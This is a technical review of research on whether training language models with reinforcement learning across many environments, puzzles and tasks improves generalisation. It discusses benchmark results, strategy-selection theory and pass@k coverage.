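None of the adaptive-difficulty studies fitted a ceiling, and showing that adaptive difficulty raises it would take much longer runs. Khatri and colleagues generally leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including early results makes the curve unstable. SCALER's whole run on the 4-billion-parameter model took about 960 GPU-hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and chips differ.

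### How much the number of environments explains

In the RACES results for one 4-billion-parameter model, the average score rose by 2.7 points, from 49.2 before training to 51.9 after training on composites of all 300 environments. Training on the first 50 environments separately accounts for 1.0 point of that gain. Adding the other 250 raised the score by 0.2 points (7 per cent of the total gain) when environments were kept separate, and by 1.1 points (41 per cent) when they were combined into composites. Composition accounts for the remaining 1.5 points under the first comparison and 0.6 under the second. Each figure comes from a single run, so this division is approximate, but adding environments helped more when they were combined.

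Difficulty can't explain all of the gain at the lower end of the scale. RLVE compared 1 to 256 environments and SCALER compared 8 to 2,739. Both used adaptive difficulty throughout, and scores still rose with more environments. The *InternBootcamp* result is weaker evidence that the number of environments matters, because its difficulty settings were fixed.

The strongest evidence that the number of environments matters comes from tool-using agents. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held the set of 10,240 tasks fixed and changed only the environments. For example, one environment might keep variables between steps while another cleared them. The study fitted an exponent of 0.41 for how quickly held-out performance improved as environments were added. The exponent was only 0.07 when the number of random seeds grew from 8 to 256 but the tools behaved the same way, so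 the gain came mostly from differences in how the environments behaved.

RLVE's 3.37-point gain can't be split between the number of environments and adaptive difficulty, because that run used all 400 environments and adaptive difficulty together. Training the same model on the same environments, with a sensible fixed difficulty range for each, would show how much of the gain depends on adapting the difficulty.

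## Why might variety transfer to new problems when repetition does not?

Practice on puzzles made the 1.5-billion-parameter RLVE model better at competition maths, and the reason isn't obvious. One explanation is that a model practising a single kind of problem learns shortcuts that earn reward only on that kind, and that variety makes those shortcuts ineffective. Another is that a varied collection still has problems of useful difficulty after a narrow one has run out of them. Variety may also favour strategies that work on many kinds of problem, such as checking an answer or splitting a problem into cases.

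### Memorised levels in video games

The best evidence for the shortcut explanation comes from video games. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Because a program generates the levels, the researchers could choose how many to use for training an agent (the system that plays the game) and then test it on others. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, always for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for two neural network designs.

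| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. All the agents had the same amount of training. The agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million different ones, while an agent with 100 levels would have played each about 20,000 times if its attempts were as long as the other agent's.

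Memorisation is the likely reason repetition does not transfer, because making memorisation harder also helped. The researchers sometimes replaced the agent's chosen move with a random one, so it couldn't rely on replaying a remembered route. This improved its results on new levels more than standard methods against overfitting did.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. In a separate experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

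### A new level is not a new set of rules

Zeng and colleagues cite the 16-game study as a precedent for environment scaling, but it supports a narrower claim. In the terms used for reasoning models, its researchers added problems within each environment but did not add environments. A new CoinRun level, for example, rearranges the obstacles but keeps the same controls, dangers and goal. They also trained a separate agent for each game, so they did not test whether practice on fifteen games helps with a sixteenth.

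A reasoning environment can already generate unlimited new problems. Yet in RLVE, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models that practised only multiplication did worst on held-out environments. Endless new problems of one kind can prevent memorisation and still leave a model with a method that is useful for little else.

Language models also seem less prone to memorising than game agents. Tan and colleagues' models tolerated many repeats of the same maths problems, and Wang and colleagues' model improved after training on just one problem. A CoinRun agent has to learn everything about the game from its levels, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and RL can improve its results just by changing which of its existing methods it uses. For language models, the greater risk from shortcuts is therefore that they come to prefer a method that works in only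 one environment, rather than that they remember particular answers.

### Adding tasks instead of examples

Studies of instruction tuning, a form of SFT that teaches models to follow written instructions, come closer to testing models on new rules. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) describes more than 1,600 language tasks, such as correcting grammar and rewriting questions. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on random subsets of up to 757 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the test score by roughly the same number of points. Adding more examples per task stopped helping at 64 examples.

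More tasks usually means more examples, but given the second result, the extra examples probably didn't cause the gain. Greater variety could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, nearly matching the 48.4 that the 3-billion-parameter model scored after training on 128.

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, extended the curve to more than 1,800 tasks with models of five sizes. They included the same eight tasks in every training set so that they could measure performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately. Scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of 57 subjects outside the training set, kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of tasks for every model except the smallest, which peaked early. Scores on the eight familiar tasks peaked when the training set had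 around 200 tasks and then fell.

Longpre and colleagues also added variety without collecting new data. They swapped the question and answer in existing examples, so the model also had to write questions for given answers. When they left out these reversed tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while its score on the eight familiar tasks stayed at 73.8. The reversed examples contained the same information as the originals, so the benefit on unfamiliar tasks must have come from using that information differently. Sancaktar and colleagues' deduction and abduction environments reverse programming problems in a similar way for RL.

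These studies support the idea that the number of tasks matters more than the number of examples, but they are only weak evidence about RLVR. Their models learned by imitating written answers, most of them short, and received no reward for reasoning their way to a correct one.

### How much does useful difficulty explain?

In both RLVE and SCALER, larger sets of environments did better than smaller ones, even though every set had adaptive difficulty. This suggests that running out of useful problems is not the only reason narrow training fails. If it were, one environment that kept getting harder would work as well as many.

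Practice on one problem can also make another learnable. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,600, the agents' average score on those levels fell from 14.0 to 10.4, as one would expect when there is more to memorise. With more levels still, the score rose again, reaching 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The researchers think skills learned on some levels helped with others. Something similar may explain why a 7-billion-parameter model could learn some *InternBootcamp* tasks only as part of a mixture.

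But this version of the explanation assumes transfer, which is what it is supposed to explain. A skill learned on one problem can help a model solve another only if it carries over, and this version doesn't explain why some skills do.

### The strategy with the most support

Cheng, Huang and colleagues give the most precise account of this. They first compared how a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 240 questions before and after RL on maths problems. They sampled 16 answers per question from each version and used another language model to group them by method. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times.

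About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear among the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods weren't necessarily new, because a method that the original model used 4 per cent of the time would have about an even chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues then built a simplified mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. For a new problem, each strategy *z* has a level of support from the training problems:

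support(*z*) = sum of *c*ᵢ over the training problems *i* on which *z* is valid

Here *c*ᵢ measures how similar the new problem is to training problem *i*, based on how the model represents the two internally. According to their theorem, after enough RL the model will use only the strategy with the most support. If several strategies tie, the model will choose among them in the same proportions as before RL. The formula does not depend on whether the winning strategy works on the new problem.

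Suppose a model can use two strategies, algebra and enumeration (listing every possibility). Algebra works on three training problems and enumeration works on a fourth. The model is then given a puzzle that only enumeration can solve, and the puzzle has a similarity of 0.5 to each training problem. Before training, the model would have chosen enumeration a third of the time.

| Training problems | Support for algebra | Support for enumeration | Chance of choosing enumeration |
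|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33% |
| 3 algebra, 1 enumeration | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 3 algebra, 3 enumeration | 1.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 3 algebra, 4 enumeration | 1.5 | 2.0 | 100% |

Training on the original four problems makes the model fail a puzzle it sometimes solved before. Adding three more enumeration problems reverses the result.

Repeating the original four problems would not help, because it would only strengthen the strategy that already has the most support. Suppose that, partway through training, the odds of choosing algebra over enumeration have risen ninefold on each algebra problem and fallen ninefold on the enumeration problem. With a similarity of 0.5, the square root of each change carries over to the puzzle. The three algebra problems therefore each multiply the puzzle's odds by 3, and the enumeration problem divides them by 3, so the odds in favour of algebra go from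 2 to 1 to 18 to 1. The model now tries enumeration on the puzzle about 5 per cent of the time, and further training will reduce that to zero.

One very similar problem can outweigh several less similar ones. If the puzzle had a similarity of 0.8 to the one enumeration problem and only 0.2 to each algebra problem, enumeration would outweigh algebra by 0.8 to 0.6. That fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that 30 well-chosen environments can beat 200.

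The theorem also suggests how variety could remove shortcuts. If a narrow trick and a general method both solve every problem in one environment, they have equal support, so the model keeps using whichever it was already more likely to use, however long it trains. Adding a second environment where only the general method works gives that method more support. The model then comes to use it on a new problem, provided that the problem is at all similar to those in the second environment. On this view, preventing shortcuts and rewarding shared strategies are largely the same thing. The strategy with the most support may not be one the developer wants, since working out what the checker rewards might also earn reward in many environments.

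### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on several simplifications:

- The model chooses from a fixed list of strategies and never invents one.
- Its internal representation of each problem stays the same throughout training.
- Training problems do not overlap with one another in that representation. (The result also holds under a somewhat weaker condition.)
- Training continues until the model settles, in very small steps, with only a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the original model.
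- The model can learn to carry out valid strategies correctly on every training problem.

Turning the choice of strategy into a score also requires assuming that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new problem. This leaves out an obvious way for practice to help, since a model that gets better at arithmetic should do better on any problem that involves it, whichever strategy it chooses.

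Real training runs also stop well before any strategy disappears completely, so the zeros and hundreds in the toy case are extremes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did not measure the similarities in a real model, so they could check only whether the results broadly fit the theorem. They counted methods only for the model trained on maths. Whether broader training preserves more methods, or favours more general ones, remains untested.

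### The same training can help one model and hurt another

Under the theorem, training can help on some tasks and hurt on others, depending on which strategies the model was most likely to use at the start. Cheng, Huang and colleagues saw both effects when they gave a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model the same maths training as the Qwen model. The table shows selected scores, including those of the Qwen copy also trained on some code.

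| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma, before | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
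| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside maths, one model improved and the other got worse, though some of the changes were small. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model was a base model without that training. This difference may matter as much as the difference in model family. Some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to present an answer properly.

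Adding code to the maths training did not produce general transfer. On the 11 tests outside maths and coding, the Qwen model trained only on maths and the one trained on maths and code improved on the same six and got worse on the same five. The added variety helped somewhat, as the model trained on both scored higher than the maths-only model on eight of those 11 tests. It also scored higher on all four maths tests, even though it saw less maths because both models trained on the same number of problems. The comparison used only one run of each kind and two domains, far fewer than hundreds of environments.

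A habit that works in maths can cause failures on other tasks. In one tool-use test, the original Qwen model made the correct request for facts about axolotls and stopped. After maths training, it made the same request, then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the request, so the checker marked it wrong. On a programming problem about summing the differences between pairs of numbers, the original model gave a correct answer in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on maths and code, every program it wrote was too slow, but successes on another problem, about switching on lamps, rose from none to 74.

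### Which subjects benefit from training on others?

A broader experiment suggests that transfer depends on what the model already knows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a collection of problems covering maths, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six domains.

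Maths, code and science scores improved even when the training problems came from another domain. Logic, simulation and table scores improved little unless the model trained on problems of that kind. The pattern was much the same for both model sizes. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained a lot of maths, code and science, so RL on almost any reasoning problems could bring out what the models had already learned. They did not test this by varying the pretraining data.

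That would help explain why puzzle environments can raise maths scores, but gains on familiar subjects don't show that the same training would help with an unfamiliar one. Even within maths and code, training on other domains helped much more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones such as AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

Transfer also varies among models trained by different teams. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models that were all strong at maths. Only some had carried their improvement over to other kinds of work.

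Harder practice can also make transfer worse. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on either a full range of maths problems or mostly hard ones. The hard set raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7, but the score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, was 73.1 instead of 82.3. HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 training steps. This is a concern for methods that keep raising the difficulty, although RLVE starts with easy problems and covers many kinds at once.

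### Do environments interfere with each other?

Training on one environment could also undo what a model learned from another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found little sign of this across their six domains. A model trained on all six together, with 3,000 problems from each, generally matched or beat models trained on a single domain.

The mixed model trained on 18,000 problems in total, so the comparison did not hold compute equal. It was still a reasonable test of whether the domains interfere with each other, because each domain had as many problems as in its single-domain run. Adding the other 15,000 did no apparent harm. However, the comparison favoured the mixed model because the researchers used each model's checkpoint with the best average across all domains, which may not have been a single-domain model's best checkpoint for its own domain.

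When the model trained only on logic problems, its answers became steadily shorter. When it trained on other domains as well, its answers to logic problems first became longer and then shorter, perhaps because it initially carried over a habit from those domains. This is some of the most direct evidence that environments influence each other through shared ways of working.

Interference may get worse as the number of tasks grows. In the instruction-tuning experiments, scores on familiar tasks began to fall after about 200 tasks. Each task may have had too small a share of the training, or the models may have run out of capacity. Limited capacity seems to be part of the reason, because Longpre and colleagues found that larger models peaked at a higher number of tasks and declined less afterward. Zhu and colleagues found that even in RL, mixing environments clearly hurt performance with images,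 but much less with text.

A broad model can also fall short of a specialist. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on all 92,000 Guru problems and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size trained with a focus on maths. The Guru model had the higher average across 17 benchmarks, 54.2 against 47.5, and solved far more logic puzzles. But on AIME 2024, a maths test, it scored 34.9 while the specialist scored 47.5. The two models differed in their training recipes as well as their data, so breadth may not be the only reason for the gap.

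## How far from the training tasks do the gains reach?

Training on many environments improves a model on new problems of the kinds it practised. How much the improvement carries over to other kinds of problems varies widely, and seems to depend on the model's earlier training more than one might expect. *InternBootcamp* trained two 32-billion-parameter models with RL on its full collection of more than 1,000 environments. Both gained over 20 points on the project's own test, but on nine outside benchmarks, one gained 4.4 points on average and the other only 0.7.

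### The same environments, two starting models

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had learned to follow instructions but had no special training in long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had learned through SFT to imitate the long worked solutions of R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The RL runs lasted up to 300 steps, with 256 problems per step.

The researchers also trained the Instruct model with SFT, both alone and followed by RL. The SFT data consisted of 55,000 of R1's solutions to problems from the collection, plus 11,000 maths examples. The first table gives scores on Bootcamp-Eval, the project's own test.

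| Bootcamp-Eval | Instruct | Instruct + RL | Instruct + SFT | Instruct + SFT + RL | R1-Distill | R1-Distill + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical puzzles | 13.4 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 52.4 | 31.5 | 41.8 |
| Algorithms | 30.4 | 60.1 | 55.4 | 61.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 |
| Logic | 43.3 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 49.8 | 70.4 |
| Cryptography | 12.4 | 18.5 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 25.4 | 36.7 |
| Mathematical modelling | 10.9 | 36.8 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 32.8 | 70.6 |
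| Character puzzles | 24.2 | 59.5 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 52.0 | 80.8 |
| Natural science | 29.9 | 48.4 | 56.6 | 44.4 | 27.7 | 45.1 |
| Language analysis | 10.0 | 72.0 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 25.0 | 52.0 |
| Overall | 24.4 | 46.9 | 61.1 | 59.5 | 31.5 | 55.7 |

The second table gives the same models' scores on the outside benchmarks.

| Outside benchmark | Instruct | Instruct + RL | Instruct + SFT | Instruct + SFT + RL | R1-Distill | R1-Distill + RL |
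|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (logic) | 19.4 | 20.3 | 36.7 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 60.7 | 60.1 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 44.7 | 44.7 | 26.2 | 60.7 | 41.6 | 51.6 |
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 39.3 | 38.0 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 69.1 | 68.3 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 10.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 | 60.5 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
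| LMB-Hard (maths) | 22.0 | 21.8 | 33.2 | 46.2 | 36.8 | 43.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 87.2 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 98.8 | 90.2 | 95.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 28.0 | 29.7 | 44.0 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 44.6 |
| Average | 42.3 | 43.0 | 53.2 | 61.8 | 52.5 | 56.9 |

RL nearly doubled the Instruct model's score on Bootcamp-Eval but barely changed most of its scores on other benchmarks. The largest change on those was 4.7 points on AIME 2025, equivalent to fewer than two of its 30 questions.

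Both models trained on the same collection, so its breadth can't explain why one improved on tasks outside it and the other barely did. A likely reason is that R1-Distill already wrote long answers in which it could check its work and try again. RL could reinforce those habits, which help in both maths contests and puzzles. The Instruct model may have improved mostly by learning a procedure for each kind of problem. The researchers did not test this explanation, and 300 steps may have been too few for the Instruct model to develop longer reasoning. RLVE's benchmark gains also came from models that could already reason at length.

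Some of R1-Distill's gain on Bootcamp-Eval probably has little to do with reasoning. It scored 31.5 before this training, while QwQ-32B, another reasoning model of the same size, scored 51.4 without it. On algorithms, R1-Distill even started below the Instruct model. It may have been losing points for the form of its answers, a problem RL would correct quickly.

Its gains outside the training environments are harder to dismiss. The largest were in programming (10.9 points on LiveCodeBench) and science (10.0 on GPQA). Two of the nine benchmarks, BBEH and KOR-Bench, partly overlap with the training material because the collection includes environments modelled on them. But R1-Distill's BBEH score fell slightly, and leaving out both benchmarks raises its average gain from 4.4 points to 5.4. The experiment didn't include a 32-billion-parameter run on a small set of environments, so it can't show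 how much of the gain needed a thousand.

### Fine-tuning first

SFT alone raised the Instruct model's average score on benchmarks outside the training tasks by 10.9 points, and RL then added another 8.6. The SFT gain is poor evidence for environments, since the training data included a stronger model's reasoning and extra maths. The RL gain is better evidence, although GPQA inflates it, and without that benchmark it is 5.4 points. The GPQA score fell from 44.7 to 26.2 after SFT, close to what guessing among four options would give, then rose to 60.7 after RL. Scores on the other two knowledge tests rose after SFT, so the drop on GPQA was probably not due to a loss of scientific knowledge.

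During the same RL stage, the score on Bootcamp-Eval, the project's own test, fell from 61.1 to 59.5, while almost all other scores improved. A developer who judged the training only by Bootcamp-Eval would have rejected this stage.

### From puzzles to mathematics

In smaller models, the gains also depend on the starting model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on REASONING GYM's algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators, then tested them on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The Qwen model's score rose from 48.5 to 58.2, while the Llama model's rose only from 45.1 to 46.2, even though Llama trained for 800 steps and Qwen for 600. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained half a point, well within sampling error.

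Within the library, training on one category of tasks could raise scores in others. A Qwen model trained only on algorithm tasks improved from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent in algebra and from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent in geometry. The geometry score started near zero, so part of its rise may just reflect better formatting. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points but lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written as text, by 2.2 points.

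In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on logic puzzles alone, using 27 kinds for the 7-billion-parameter model and 35 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's score rose from 4.5 to 19.6 on AIME 2024 and from 68.6 to 82.0 on MATH500. Qwen's Instruct model of the same size scored 10.0 on AIME and 82.2 on MATH500, so ordinary post-training could evidently have produced much of the MATH500 gain. The AIME result is more interesting because it exceeds the Instruct model's score, though the test has only 30 questions.

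A second SynLogic experiment is a better test of breadth. Liu, Fan and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter base model on maths and code, with and without puzzles, for the same number of steps:

| Benchmark | Maths and code | Maths, code and puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (logic) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 34.5 | 35.8 |
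| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |

Puzzles made up more than a quarter of the larger mixture, so the model had less practice at maths and code, yet it still did slightly better at both. But the big improvements were on two logic benchmarks from which the researchers had drawn some of their puzzle types, so most of the benefit was on tasks similar to the training tasks.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enigmata*, report gains in maths and science from adding 36 kinds of puzzle to the training of a model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model that did well at maths, but according to ByteDance Seed's *Enigmata* project page, its training included maths problems as well as puzzles, both in SFT and in the RL that followed. Its maths results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of puzzles alone.

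### Is one game enough?

Several teams have improved a model's reasoning scores by training it on a single game or puzzle. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model played Kuhn Poker, a very small card game, against itself. It averaged 43.4 on eight benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge, compared with 37.4 for a model that learned the same game through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers found that the model carried habits such as working through cases from the game into its maths solutions. *SAT-RL* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on one logic benchmark with the help of a symbolic solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints. The model's score on Enigmata's puzzles rose from 33.9 to 59.9. It had little room to improve on AIME 2025, where it went from 208 correct answers in 240 attempts to 212 and solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once both before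 and after training.

In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of a model on each of seven puzzles, including Sudoku and nonograms, and another copy on all seven. Before training, the model averaged 44.5 on seven maths benchmarks. After training, the single-puzzle copies averaged between 44.0 and 46.8, and the copy trained on all seven puzzles averaged 48.2.

They credit the diversity of the training, but the benchmark scores only weakly support this. The whole gain comes from three small tests: AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and a Chinese university entrance exam. Judging by the scores, these have 30, 40 and 91 questions, and the model answered each question once. Across the other four benchmarks, the all-puzzle copy scored 0.7 points lower than the untrained model on average.

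In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) contrasted varied training tasks with repeated ones more sharply. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100 text-based game tasks, another on 100 fixed maths problems, and a third on 100 fixed coding problems, using the same learning rate, group size and batch size. They then tested every copy on 3,100 problems from REASONING GYM, with three attempts at each.

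| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| 100 coding problems | 59.0 |
| 100 maths problems | 62.3 |
| 100 game tasks | 63.5 |

Training on the games produced the larger gain, but training on the hundred maths problems produced 84 per cent as much. The 1.2-point difference is larger than the test's sampling error, although each kind of training had only one run. The games' lead also depends on the scoring method. The maths-trained model did better when answers had to be short, and it solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts (74.7 per cent against 74.2).

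Much of the improvement may come from the model finishing more of its answers within the token limit. The share of answers that hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens fell from 23 per cent before training on games to 7 per cent after. On a separate set of maths contests, where the limit was twice as high, the score was almost the same before training on games (78.6) and after (78.4). Results on two software-engineering benchmarks were inconclusive.

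Gains in maths therefore don't require many environments, at least when a model has untapped ability that almost any RL can bring out. Wang, Yang and colleagues reached a similar result by training on a single maths problem, and many different problems worked. Adding new kinds of task helped most clearly on tests that resemble those tasks, as with SynLogic's logic scores.

### New ability or greater reliability?

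A model's score can rise because it solves problems that were previously beyond it, or because it more often finds solutions it could already reach. Researchers try to tell these apart by allowing many attempts. If *p* is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then

pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With one attempt, this is ordinary accuracy. With hundreds, it comes closer to counting the problems that the model can solve at all, which researchers call its coverage. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one while almost eliminating its occasional successes on the other:

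| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 3% | 31.5% | nearly 100% |
| After | 95% | 0.01% | 47.5% | 51% |

Average accuracy has risen by half, yet a user who could afford 256 attempts would now solve only one problem reliably instead of two.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, watched this happen on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They chose it because a program can list every valid solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new problems:

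| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage rose at first, partly because the untrained model rarely wrote a valid answer of any kind. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose more than fivefold while pass@256 fell by a third. Whether RL widened or narrowed this model's coverage therefore depends on which earlier checkpoint is the baseline.

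Training had made the model better at completing the lost solutions but less likely to start them. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening that the trained model now rarely tried, such as "4 ×", and left the rest to the model, its success rate rose from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. With the same kind of help, the rate at step 50 had been only 11.3 per cent.

### The dispute over coverage

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RLVR often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large *k*. They found this pattern across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). They concluded that RLVR does not give a model reasoning ability beyond the base model's. The same year, the ProRL researchers at NVIDIA argued the opposite, reporting that prolonged RL had broadened their model's coverage. ProRL combined unusually long training with a broad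 mix of tasks, so either could have caused the broader coverage.

Later work supports part of each position. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the model had initially failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable as training continued, so the total fell. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had initially failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A falling total can therefore hide real gains, and the choice of training problems affects whether the total rises or falls.

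In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL could reduce a model's coverage, measured by pass@1024, on some tasks and increase it on others. After RL on maths, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 usually rose on maths benchmarks while its pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On BoxNet, a REASONING GYM task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's coverage on BoxNet also grew, although its pass@1 fell.

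The BoxNet result shows that coverage can grow on a task far from the training material, but it doesn't show that the model invented a new method. If training raises the chance of success on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 10 to 87 per cent, even though the model could already produce the solution. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that shifting probability among a model's existing strategies can by itself raise or lower coverage. For someone who can make only a few attempts, though, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 can hardly solve the problem.

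The BoxNet result is also not evidence for adding environments, because the training was entirely maths. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did find a sign that the mix of training tasks matters. The Qwen model trained on maths alone and the one trained on maths and code had scores that moved in opposite directions on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

No published study appears to measure pass@k across a range of environment counts. Sancaktar and colleagues came closest. Their mixture of four programming environments beat a single environment at pass@10 but not at pass@1, which is consistent with variety preserving more ways to solve a problem. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) measured pass@k up to 128 attempts for 15 training mixtures, but varied the depth and complexity of the problems rather than the number of environments. On analogy problems, models trained on almost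 every mixture scored about 85 per cent with either one attempt or 128. The model trained on one mixture scored about 55 per cent with one attempt, but also reached about 85 per cent with 128.

The missing measurement could be made with the models Zeng and colleagues trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, by sampling a few hundred answers per held-out problem instead of one. If training on more environments preserves a wider range of strategies, its advantage should grow with the number of attempts. The advantage should shrink if the extra environments mainly make models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach.

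## Does the pattern hold for tool-using agents and for large models?

Tool-using agents also tend to do better after training in more environments, but the evidence is weaker than it is for puzzles. The direct comparisons use models of 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, and most of these comparisons probably changed the amount of data or repetition along with the number of environments. Developers of models with hundreds of billions of parameters report training on large collections of environments and seeing clear gains from RL, but they mostly measure the effects of factors other than the number of environments, such as compute or the kind of environment.

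### Tools, turns and a final state

With a puzzle generator, the model answers one question and is graded on that answer. An agent environment is more like a piece of software, with a state, such as the contents of a database, and tools that read or change it. The model acts over many turns and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The checker usually inspects the final state. A new application with its own tools therefore counts as a new environment even under Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, whereas a new puzzle is arguably only a new task.

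Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, built 94 imitation web applications for training agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. One of their checkers suits a team-chat application. Suppose the request is to rename a channel "engineering" and post a message in it (the wording is invented, but the marks follow their checker):

1. The training code loads a starting state of users, channels and messages into a private session, so that parallel attempts can't affect each other.
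2. The model receives the request and a screenshot, and chooses an action, such as opening the channel's settings.
3. The application updates its state and returns a new screenshot. This continues until the model finishes or runs out of turns.
4. The checker compares the final state with the starting one. It gives 0.25 if the first channel is now called "engineering", another 0.25 if the first message in that channel has changed, and the rest for further conditions.

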